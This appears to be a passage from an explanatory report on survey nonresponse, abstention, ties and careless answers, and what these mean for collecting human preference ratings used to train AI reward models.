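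The survey firm SSRS has more direct evidence from a panel of people it surveys repeatedly. It checked whether the presidential preferences that members stated before mid-July 2024 predicted which surveys they answered that year. After controlling for demographics, it found no significant relationship for most surveys, whether or not it also controlled for party. This does not contradict the task force's findings, because SSRS could only study people who had joined its panel. If committed Trump supporters had declined to join, the analysis would not have detected it.

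In the November 2026 midterms the polls erred in the other direction and underestimated a Democratic wave, as Rothschild (2026) reported in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*. The final averages had the wrong candidate ahead for governor of Texas and for a Senate seat in South Carolina, according to Stevenson (2026) in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*. National polls put the Democrats about 9 points ahead in House voting, but the party was on course to win by about 14 when Morris (2026) analysed the results in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*.

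Morris, a pollster who also served on the 2024 task force, attributes most of the error to turnout, though Democrats might have become less willing to respond. In his analysis, the better polls had politically representative samples, but their models wrongly predicted which respondents would vote. This is one pollster's early assessment, and others disagree.

The elections suggest that nonresponse was related to people's votes in 2020 and, less strongly, in 2024, and that it was probably not the main problem in 2026. The average errors in the 2018 and 2022 midterms were under one point in either direction. Subtracting the 2020 bias from every later poll would have made the 2026 error larger.

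### Do reluctant respondents resemble people who never answer?

Researchers usually can't question people who never respond, so they often study people who almost didn't, such as those who answered only after many calls or after first refusing. The idea, known as the *continuum of resistance*, is that people range from very willing to completely unwilling to respond, so the last to respond should resemble those who never do. If support for a policy is 70% among people who answer the first request, 65% among those who need one reminder and 60% among those who need two, a researcher might guess that it is about 55% among those who never answer.

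Curtin, Presser and Singer (2000) used call records from a long-running US survey of consumer confidence to test how less persistence would have affected the results. Dropping people who needed more than five calls would have reduced the response rate by about 25 percentage points, and dropping those who initially refused would have reduced it by 5 to 10. Neither change had a noticeable effect on the monthly estimates. With a full year of data, excluding the hard-to-reach people made a very small difference, and excluding the initial refusers made none.

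This shows that persistence made little difference to that measure, but not that the roughly 30% who never answered were similar, because the study had no data on them. Lin and Schaeffer (1995) could check because they had court records of child support for both participants and nonparticipants in a survey. They tried using the most difficult respondents as stand-ins for all nonrespondents. They also tried matching by type, using hard-to-reach respondents to represent people who were never contacted and persuaded refusers to represent those who kept refusing. Neither method reliably estimated the bias from nonresponse.

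A likely reason is that the continuum combines different kinds of resistance. Someone who answers on the eighth call may have been travelling, so we learn little from them about people who hang up on every pollster. Further attempts also tend to reach more of the same kinds of people. *Science and survey management* describes Groves and Heeringa's idea of "phase capacity", the point at which more effort with the same method barely changes the estimates. The estimates may be stable then only because the method has reached everyone it is going to reach. To learn more, researchers need a method that attracts different people, such as offering a payment or visiting in person, ideally with a random sample of those who have not answered.

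This gives developers a reason to be careful with ratings from users who rate a reply only after a third prompt. Those ratings reflect the opinions of people who eventually give in, and users who dismissed all three prompts may have quite different opinions. Some of those who gave in may also have pressed a button only to make the prompt go away.

### What carries over to AI feedback

Paid rating is the closest to an ordinary survey. The company knows who received each comparison, so when a rater skips one, it can look at that rater's other judgments, much as a survey researcher would with item nonresponse. But as with the SSRS panel, its records cover only people who agreed to take part, so it can't tell from them how people who never applied for the work would have judged the answers.

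Product feedback is further from a survey because nobody draws a sample. A service can still count how many replies it displayed and calculate a response rate, but Groves and Peytcheva's results suggest that this rate is a poor guide to bias. The developer can learn more by asking why people click and whether that reason is related to what the ratings are meant to measure. If programmers mostly click when code fails to run, their ratings will exaggerate how often it fails, but could still fairly reflect whether they prefer Python or JavaScript. People who gave up on the product are missing from the count altogether, like the homes for which the Census Bureau had no email address.

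Survey researchers can ask everyone the same question, and the answers do not usually change it. With a thumbs button, people rate a different reply each time, written by the system being rated. The quality of that reply affects both the user's opinion and whether they care enough to respond. Training on the ratings then changes later replies, and with them people's reasons to click.

This weakens the argument that biased data can still track trends, because that argument assumes the bias stays roughly constant. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users are dissatisfied and 20% of them complain, producing 80 complaints. An update then replaces obvious failures with subtle ones. The same number of users are dissatisfied, but only 10% of them are annoyed enough to complain, so complaints fall to 40. On the developer's chart, the update appears to have halved failures.

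## Should raters be allowed to abstain, and how should a model use it?

A company that pays people to compare answers has to decide what they can do when neither answer seems better. It can make them pick one anyway, let them call a tie, or let them pass. The choice affects how many judgments the company collects and what those judgments mean. Developers often change the labels before training.

### What rating interfaces offer

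One of the first RLHF experiments let raters abstain. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games. Raters could choose the better clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The researchers split the label for an equal pair evenly between the two clips, and left pairs that raters could not compare out of the training data.

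Interfaces for rating language models have often given raters less room to abstain, and Anthropic's early scale forced a choice every time. Meta's raters for Llama 2, released in 2023, also had to pick an answer, but they then graded how much better it was. The lowest grade, "negligibly better or unsure", combined having a weak preference with having none. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that Meta experimented with a training formula that aimed for a larger score gap when the grade was higher. The lowest grade added nothing to the target gap, so an unsure rater's pick counted as an ordinary win.

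For Llama 3, Meta again collected four grades. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same label and discarded the two weaker grades. A hesitant pick that would have counted as a full win in the earlier model therefore had no effect on Llama 3.

It is hard to know what most companies do now. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which grade preferences on seven levels from −3 to +3. Afsharrad and colleagues apply a framework to them in which the middle level covers both raters who find the answers about equal and raters who are unsure which is better. Another public dataset, MultiPref, has four raters for each of its 10,000 pairs and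 lets them mark a tie.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website, now called Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the replies. Visitors could choose either model, "tie" or "both are bad". The site's ranking code has counted both of the last two options as draws, so two excellent answers had the same effect on the ranking as two useless ones. Visitors can also skip the vote by leaving, which doesn't affect the ranking.

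| Source of the ratings | Options besides a clear winner | Treatment before training or ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | "Equal" and "cannot compare" | Splits equal pairs evenly, drops the others |
| Anthropic's early scale | None | Records a winner for every pair |
| Llama 2 | "Negligibly better or unsure", after picking | Keeps the pick as an ordinary win |
| Llama 3 | "Slightly better" and "marginally better", after picking | Discards both |
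| Arena | "Tie" and "both are bad" | Counts both as draws |

Some datasets let raters mark ties, but their final labels don't record them. Raters for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, could mark two answers as about equal, but the published label shows only which answer the majority preferred.

### Does an "unsure" option improve the data?

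The main argument for letting people abstain is that forcing them to choose makes them report opinions they don't have. Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked Americans about a fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act". About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the same concern about raters and recommends giving them an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option. It also advises developers not to penalise raters for using the option, and to track how often they use it, because frequent use may point to an ambiguous item or unclear criteria.

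The argument against an abstain option is that it lets people avoid thinking. Survey researchers call this *satisficing*, or settling for an answer that is good enough to get past the question. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) tested the two views in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, using nine experiments in three household surveys. Some respondents received a "no opinion" option and others got the same question without it.

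People were most likely to take the option to abstain if they had less education, put little effort into the survey, or reached the question late in the questionnaire. They also took it more often when they answered in secret than aloud. This pattern fits satisficing, although less educated people may also have fewer opinions on some topics.

Krosnick and colleagues therefore also looked at the quality of the answers. If the "no opinion" option mainly filters out guesses, removing it should make people's answers less consistent when they are asked again later, and less responsive to changes in the question that ought to affect a real opinion. The researchers found neither effect. Many people who would have chosen "no opinion" apparently had opinions they could report when pressed.

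In some ways, raters resemble the people who were most drawn to the option. They work alone at a screen, often through long batches, and a quick "unsure" saves them reading two long answers. But the surveys asked about attitudes, which people can often work out by thinking for a moment. A rater who doesn't know chemistry can't work out which of two descriptions of a reaction is correct. The experiments are a reasonable argument against offering "no preference" on questions of tone or style, but a much weaker one for making people judge facts they can't check.

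Neither group of researchers studied people comparing chatbot answers. A developer could test this by giving a random half of its raters the option to abstain and showing all raters some of the same pairs again a week later. If the forced choices were as repeatable as the voluntary ones, the developer would be losing useful judgments by letting raters abstain.

### Paying people to skip

The dispute assumes that raters are paid the same whether they answer or skip. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2015) designed a payment rule that makes skipping worthwhile only for raters who are unsure. The developer mixes in check questions, whose answers it already knows, without revealing which they are. Each rater starts with a small bonus. A correct answer to a check question multiplies the bonus by a fixed amount, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

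Suppose the developer wants raters to answer only when they are at least 75% sure. The multiplier is then 1/0.75, or 4/3. With three check questions and a maximum bonus of 64 cents, the bonus starts at 27 cents and grows to 36, 48 and 64 cents with successive correct answers.

A rater who has answered two check questions correctly has 48 cents and keeps it if they skip the third. If they are 60% sure of their answer, answering is worth 0.6 × 64, or 38 cents on average, so they should skip. If they are 90% sure, answering is worth 58 cents on average, so they should answer. The two options are equal at exactly 75%, whatever the bonus was before the question, because every outcome multiplies the bonus by a fixed factor.

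The rule also discourages guessing. Someone who guesses on three two-way questions has a one in eight chance of earning 64 cents, or 8 cents on average. Someone who skips all three keeps the starting bonus of 27 cents. That is a lot for no work, but the starting bonus shrinks as the developer adds check questions, and with ten of them it is under 6% of the maximum.

Shah and Zhou proved that this is the only rule that gives raters the right incentive and also pays the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted check question wrong. In preliminary experiments with more than 900 worker-task pairs, the rule significantly reduced errors for the same cost or less.

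Paying raters based on check questions is harder when they are judging preferences, because check questions need correct answers. A developer can plant a factual error in one of two answers, but there is no correct answer to which of two poems is better. Treating the majority's choice as correct would reward raters for predicting the majority. Raters with unusual tastes would earn more by hiding them or skipping, so the developer would lose the rarest opinions.

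Even when the payments work perfectly, a skip shows only that the rater was less than 75% sure. The answers may have been very close, or the rater may not have known enough to tell them apart.

### A formula with room for ties

If raters can call a tie, the developer needs a way to learn from it, but the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for ties. Rao and Kupper extended it in 1967 to include them, reasoning that a judge can't perceive very small differences. In their model, each judge has a noisy impression of how much better A is than B. The judge chooses A if the impression exceeds a threshold in A's favour, chooses B if it exceeds the same threshold in B's favour, and otherwise declares a tie.

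Let d be the score gap, rA − rB, and let ν be a number of at least 1 that sets how readily people declare ties. The probabilities are:

P(prefers A) = 1/(1 + ν × exp(−d))

P(prefers B) = 1/(1 + ν × exp(d))

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(prefers A) × P(prefers B)

The three probabilities always sum to one. When ν is 1, ties never happen and the first line is the Bradley-Terry formula. When ν is 2 and the answers are equally good, each outcome has a probability of one third.

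Suppose A is one point better and ν is 2. The probability of preferring A is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.368), or 57.6%, and the probability of preferring B is 1/(1 + 2 × 2.718), or 15.5%. The remaining 26.9% is the probability of a tie.

A developer who fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula to these votes has to do something with the ties:

- Dropping them leaves 57.6 votes for A for every 15.5 for B. The estimated gap is the logarithm of that ratio, ln(3.71), or 1.31. This is too large, because the ties were evidence that the answers were close.
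- Assigning each tie by coin flip adds 13.4 points to both sides, giving 71.0% to 29.0%. The estimated gap is 0.90, which is slightly too small.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) derives the general formula for the coin-flip error. The error always shrinks the gap, by at most ln((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), which is 0.22 points when ν is 2 and 0.96 when ν is 5.

Their calculation also applies to forced choice if people with no preference pick at random. In practice, they may choose by something superficial, such as length. If B is longer and 80% of the people who would have declared a tie pick it for that reason, A wins 63% of the votes and the estimated gap falls to 0.53. The reward model would then learn to reward length, which it would not learn from random choices.

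If ν is the same everywhere, neither dropping ties nor splitting them changes which answer scores higher. But ν may vary by topic. If raters declare ties freely about code (ν = 2) but never about poems (ν = 1), dropping the ties turns two equal gaps of 1 into 1.31 for code and 1.00 for poems. Larger score differences affect the main model's training more, so preferences about code would get extra weight only because raters declare more ties there.

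Dropping ties is sometimes correct, however. Davidson's 1970 formula keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins the same as in Bradley-Terry and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. If raters' choices follow this formula, dropping ties gives the right gap and splitting them makes it too small. With a true gap of 1 and the same one-third chance of a tie between equal answers, splitting ties gives an estimated gap of 0.66.

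Votes on one pair can't show which formula is right. If 57.6% of votes favor A, 15.5% favor B and 26.9% are ties, Rao and Kupper's formula fits exactly with a gap of 1, and Davidson's fits exactly with a gap of 1.31. A third answer, C, makes a test possible, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If the votes between B and C split the same way as those between A and B, Rao and Kupper's formula predicts that the log ratio of A's wins to C's will be 2.52, while Davidson's predicts 2.62. Detecting that difference would take thousands of votes.

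### Experiments with tied pairs

Liu, Ge and Zhu were among the first to apply Rao and Kupper's formula to language models. They had no human ratings with ties, so they used two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to judge whether the answers in each pair from an Anthropic dataset were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. This fourfold difference suggests that the models' labels were a poor substitute for human ratings.

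They then trained small models with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, using the change in their probabilities in place of the scores. The version with ties won more often against ordinary DPO as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose. It did less well when Qwen2 had labelled the ties, perhaps because Qwen2 labelled too many pairs as tied.

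In a separate test, they used their formula to correct the original data, in which raters could not declare ties. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the ordinary version in 56% of Llama 3's clear verdicts and 54% of Qwen2's.

At about the same time, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested both tie formulas on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When they added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better version as the winner, the model got worse. When they used either tie formula instead, the model performed about as well as one trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the starting model.

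Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could recognise ties in new sentences. In one setting, the model trained only on clear pairs identified 87% of clear pairs and 33% of tied ones. The model trained with ties included, using Rao and Kupper's formula, identified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of tied ones. Discarding close pairs had left the first model with strong preferences between translations of nearly equal quality.

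Liu, Pan and colleagues objected that reward models don't need a special formula for ties, because they have to capture which answers people prefer, not how often people declare a tie. They proposed giving a tie the label 0.5, halfway between a win for A and a win for B. This has the same average effect as choosing the label by coin flip, with less noise. The method is correct if the average label matches the share of the population that prefers A, which they assume. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, the method still makes the error of 0.10 in the worked example.

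Their results do not clearly favour adding ties. They kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the tied share, using labels from a larger reward model. With a quarter of the pairs tied, accuracy on similar data rose by about one percentage point for both models. On a separate benchmark, one model went from 76.6% to 76.7% and the other from 83.2% to 84.9%, but larger shares of ties sometimes lowered accuracy. When every pair was tied, both models failed, because giving every answer the same score fits such data perfectly.

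They also objected that developers must set ν by hand and that the formula covers only three outcomes, while companies collect finer grades. Afsharrad and colleagues fixed both problems in 2026. Their method places several thresholds along the score gap, so that a small gap falls in the middle band, a larger one in "slightly better", and so on. It learns the thresholds from the ratings together with the scores. With only three outcomes and symmetrical thresholds, the method is the same as Rao and Kupper's model.

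They trained three language models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and evaluated them on two benchmarks. The symmetrical version of their method had the highest average in seven of the twelve combinations, and older methods with hand-picked settings won four of the other five. The advantage was clearer in the size of errors. In one comparison, its mistakes favoured the worse answer by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for ordinary Bradley-Terry, and it made fewer of them (282 compared with 433). Some of the difference in size may arise because the two methods can score on different scales.

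These experiments support keeping close pairs in the data and using a training method that can represent them. They provide little evidence about abstention, because most of the ties came from models or automatic scores. The ties in HelpSteer came from people, but Afsharrad and colleagues treat every middle label as a small gap, even when the rater was merely unsure.

### Ties, disagreement and "I cannot judge"

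The same middle label can result from three different situations. The answers may be equally good. They may be very different, with raters divided over which is better. Or one may be clearly better, but the rater lacks the knowledge to see it.

Suppose an interface offers only "A", "B" and "no preference", and 100 raters judge each of three pairs:

| Pair | A | B | No preference | Gap if "no preference" counts as half a vote each | Gap if the developer drops it |
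|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers to a sum | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| A detailed essay and a brief one | 48 | 48 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe and unsafe drug doses | 9 | 1 | 90 | 0.16 | 2.20 |

In the last pair, only ten raters knew enough to judge, and nine of them chose the safe dose. The other ninety pressed "no preference" because they didn't know. Counting these abstentions as ties almost erases the difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one. Dropping them leaves only the votes of the raters who knew, though ten votes give a rough estimate. But dropping real ties is wrong because it exaggerates small gaps, as the earlier example showed.

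A tie should move the two options' scores closer together, while "cannot judge" should leave them unchanged, so the developer needs a separate button for each. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) describes an interface with both. If raters have only one "unsure" button, the developer can't tell which answer they meant.

"Both bad" needs separate treatment too, since it concerns the quality of the answers in absolute terms. A rater may think both are unacceptable and still find one less harmful. Lambert points out that a model can learn from a comparison in which every answer is wrong, as long as the label correctly identifies the better one. An interface could ask which answer is better and, separately, whether either is acceptable. (Some raters would refuse to rank two harmful answers on principle, which is a different matter from finding them equally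 bad.)

Arena's votes show that a draw may reveal little about the models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of these votes, in which 30–40% were draws. The usual ranking systems treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally able, and move their ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues ignored draws while updating the ratings, predictions of later votes, including draws, improved by 0.5–3% on average, depending on the system. Omitting the same number of votes at random brought no such improvement.

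They also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, compared with other questions. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference to the chance of a draw. For example, two models of very different ability can both correctly name the capital of France.

This doesn't contradict Rao and Kupper's model as applied to answers. Two correct replies to an easy question are about equal, so a reward model should give them similar scores. But that doesn't mean the models that wrote them are equal, so a leaderboard can reasonably ignore draws that a reward model should learn from.

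*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether reward models handle such cases. Its "Ties" questions, such as naming a prime number below ten, have several valid answers. A reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it earns more credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If it scores 2, 3, 5 and 7 very differently, training will teach the main model to favour one of them for no reason.

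Measuring disagreement requires more than one rater per pair of answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements to find their causes. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear prompts in about a fifth of each. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24% respectively. Much of the disagreement therefore came from differences in taste or interpretation, which more careful rating would not remove.

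Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models could tell disagreement from agreement. They trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict raters' scores, with the raters' labels combined by majority vote. The predicted difference between two answers was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most considered the answers tied, and 1.34 when raters were strongly divided, with some much preferring each answer. A language model trained using this reward model would be pushed towards one side of a dispute almost as firmly as towards a consensus.

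A tie formula would not solve this, because a 48–48 split and a true tie both imply a gap of zero. Users will all be satisfied with either answer to the sum, but about half will be disappointed by whichever essay they read. To represent this disagreement, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range means that people differ about the answer.

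These models picked the preferred answer about as accurately as ordinary reward models and were better at detecting disputes. Given one strongly disputed pair and one other pair, the best versions ranked the disputed pair as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The improvement is small, so a developer who wants to know where people disagree still needs several raters for at least some pairs.

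### Learning from when people abstain

If raters abstain mainly when answers are close, an abstention is evidence that the answers are close, even when no rater gives a verdict. Statisticians would call these verdicts "missing not at random", but here the pattern helps because the developer knows roughly why raters abstain and has a record of each abstention.

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) analysed abstention in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*. In active learning, the system chooses which questions to ask. In their simplest case, it must find a boundary on a line, such as the level of formality at which people stop calling a letter "too casual" and start calling it "too formal". People make more mistakes and abstain more often near the boundary.

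Their algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the boundary and asks repeatedly about points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, and people abstain 40% of the time at 25 and 80% of the time at 50. If the boundary were below 25, abstention should fall or stay the same between 25 and 50. It rose, so the boundary must be above 25, and the algorithm can discard the bottom quarter. The algorithm also uses the answers people do give, and discards a section when either kind of evidence is strong enough. It then repeats this on the remaining interval.

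Abstentions are most useful close to the boundary, where the answers carry almost no information. If only 10% of people answer at a point there, and 51% of those who do are right, reliably detecting that slight majority would take about 20,000 answers, or about 200,000 requests. If 20% answer at a point further away, about 200 requests at each point would be enough to detect the difference in abstention. Yan and colleagues proved that when abstention rises towards the boundary, the system can need far fewer requests to reach a given precision.

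For a reward model, the boundary is where two answers have equal scores. Under Rao and Kupper's formula with ν = 2, the share of ties falls from 33% when the gap in scores is 0 to 27% at 1 point, 15% at 2 and 7% at 3. The share of ties helps estimate the size of the gap, but only the votes for A and B show which answer is better. Small gaps are also hard to estimate from ties, since 33% and 27% are hard to tell apart without hundreds of raters.

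The method depends on raters abstaining for the assumed reason. Ninety of the hundred raters abstained on the drug doses, and a system that treated abstention as a sign that two options were close in quality would conclude that the doses were about equally good. Tired raters would also mislead it, because if they abstained on the last pairs they saw, those pairs would look closely matched.

A developer can check why raters abstained by sending a random sample of the abstained pairs to specialists. If the specialists also find them hard to separate, the pairs are probably close and the abstentions can count as ties. If the specialists answer easily and agree with each other, the original raters lacked knowledge. The developer should then use the specialists' verdicts and send such pairs only to specialists.

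## How can a low-effort answer be told from a considered one?

An abstention shows up in the record, but a careless answer looks just like a careful one. To find careless answers, developers have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether a person gives the same answer when asked the same question twice.

### Two reasons an answer may mean little

Satisficing, the habit of settling for a good-enough answer, comes in degrees. *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures in surveys* (Krosnick, 1991) distinguishes people who think about a question incompletely from people who don't think about it at all. Both take shortcuts, such as picking the first option that seems reasonable, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, or giving very different things the same score. A rater can likewise choose the first acceptable reply or give everything seven out of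 ten.

A satisficing rater may have a preference but not take the trouble to work it out. Other people have no preference. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, studied Americans who answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Answers changed most between interviews on whether government or private business should handle things like housing and utilities. Converse thought that many people had never considered this question and would not consider it again until the next interview. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

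The two problems need different remedies. Shorter batches or better pay may lead a satisficing rater to read more carefully, but they can't give someone a view on a matter that means nothing to them.

### Why a careless answer can do more harm than a blank

Suppose 100 raters receive the same two replies, A and B. Among people who read them properly, 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B. Sixty of the raters read the replies properly. The other forty don't, but their preferences would split the same way if they did.

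| What the forty do | Votes for A | Votes for B | Estimated score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the question blank | 48 | 12 | 1.39 |
| Click at random | 68 | 32 | 0.75 |
| Pick the longer reply, which is B | 48 | 52 | −0.08 |

The blanks reduce the amount of data the developer gets but leave the gap unchanged. Random clicks shrink the gap by nearly half, and the shortcut reverses it. A developer can shuffle which reply appears on the left, so that people who always click the left one have the same effect as people who click at random. Shuffling doesn't correct for people who choose by length.

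Careless scores can also create false patterns. If some raters give every reply a nine for both accuracy and politeness, and others give fives throughout, the two qualities will seem to go together. *Satisficing*, an early paper on survey answers, found that this habit can badly distort correlations. A blank is easier to deal with, because a developer can see it and send the question to someone else.

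### Ratings that contradict each other

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply these ideas to feedback on AI. They divide ratings into four types and suggest a different treatment for each:

- A *non-attitude* comes from a rater who has no preference. The developer should drop it or give it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. It contains some information but may change with the wording or the occasion, so the developer should interpret it cautiously.
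- A *measurement artifact* results from a faulty question or a misread task. The developer should fix the question or screen the raters.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if they are not fully settled, and is suitable for training.

To tell a low-effort answer from a considered one, a developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or compare the rater's answers on related items. None of these checks would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

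The researchers looked for contradictions in two public datasets: PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people score how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They paired similar prompts for which the same person had given scores, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. Some of the PRISM differences may be reasonable, because a rater can properly give different scores to different replies. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the replies were also identical in only 65.

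Stronger evidence comes from 44 cases in which the same person scored the same reply from the same model more than once and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. One person gave an ordinary response to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another was scoring a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive, and gave it 87 and then 54. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

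This breakdown depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about them. But a rater who had just seen a warmer greeting might have had a reason to rate an ordinary one lower.

In PluriHarms, raters saw each prompt only once, so the researchers compared their scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent, and in 17% of the comparisons within those pairs, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters on average scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher, so some may have seen a real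 difference.

### Does inconsistency mean that someone has no preference?

Converse's figure of 13 in 20 people answering the same way twice fits two very different accounts. In the first, 30% of people have firm opinions and always give the same answer, while the other 70% toss a coin. Half of the coin-tossers give matching answers by luck, so 30% + 35%, or 65%, of people answer the same way twice. In the second, everyone has a real leaning, half in each direction, and follows it 77% of the time. The chance that a person's two answers match is then 0.77² + 0.23², which is also about 65%.

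Asking a third time would not distinguish between the two accounts, because under both, 47.5% of people would give the same answer all three times. Few developers ask anyone the same question four times, but doing so would help, because 26% of people would give each answer twice under the first account, compared with 18% under the second.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) came closer to the second account. They argued that people are ambivalent about most political issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind first. Someone like this can contradict themselves and still have real views. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this. They say that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on.

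Filtering out inconsistent raters can easily remove people who have a real preference. Suppose people who lean towards A pick it 77% of the time, and a developer shows each pair twice and drops every rater who contradicts themselves. This rule would discard 35% of the people with that leaning and keep half of any pure guessers. It would be better to keep both answers, because a reward model can learn a modest score gap of about 1.2 points from the 77% rate over many showings.

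Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how filtering out less consistent raters affects the labels. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median for consistency, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. In simulations that drew five raters for each prompt, removing the less consistent half changed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

The measure behind this split uses a person's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, rather than repeated scores for the same prompt. It divides the variance of those scores by the variance expected for a random set of prompts that the same person scored. Someone who scores every self-harm prompt 100 therefore looks more consistent than someone who gives 20 to a question about warning signs and 90 to a request for methods, even if the second person would repeat both scores exactly a month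 later. The first person also has the higher average, so the measure itself may have produced part of the link between consistency and severity.

The researchers report in an appendix that 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Removing any half of the voters can change a narrow majority, and the researchers do not compare these counts with the effect of removing a random half. They also found no separate cluster of bad raters, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their result shows that harm labels depend a good deal on which raters a developer keeps, but not that the others were careless. Dropping the more permissive half would change whose values the model learns.

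Nor does consistency prove that someone has thought about an answer. A rater who always picks the longer reply will pass every repeated item.

### Questions with known answers

A developer can also mix in comparisons that have an obvious right answer. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) hired 90 people to make nine comparisons each, choosing the safer of two replies. Two of the nine were checks. Half of the raters saw checks that included an instruction to choose a particular reply, while the rest saw checks that looked like ordinary comparisons.

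Raters who passed both hidden checks chose correctly in 92.2% of the other seven comparisons, compared with 81.1% for those who failed at least one. With visible instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The hidden checks separated the groups better, though the groups were small. Two checks are also very few, since someone who guesses on both will pass both a quarter of the time.

Adding more checks helps less than one might expect, because raters adjust their effort in response. If a bonus depends on passing a very accurate test, a rater can work just hard enough to pass. To keep raters at the effort it wants, the company has to set the pass mark close to that level, and some raters who work that hard will then fail by bad luck. Liu and colleagues proved that this failure rate falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks, so going from 10 checks to 100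 reduces it by a factor of about 4.5. If raters did not adjust their effort, it would fall exponentially.

Raters may also learn to recognise the checks and make an effort only on those. Even a perfectly hidden check must have a clear right answer, so passing it does not show that a rater thought hard about a close or contested comparison.

### Response times

A very short response time can rule out careful reading, but response time alone can't confirm it. At about 240 words a minute, two 300-word replies take two and a half minutes to read, so a rater who decides in five seconds has not read them in full. If the rater takes ten minutes, they may have read the replies twice or been doing something else. A minimum response time can also penalise experts, who may spot a fatal error in the first line.

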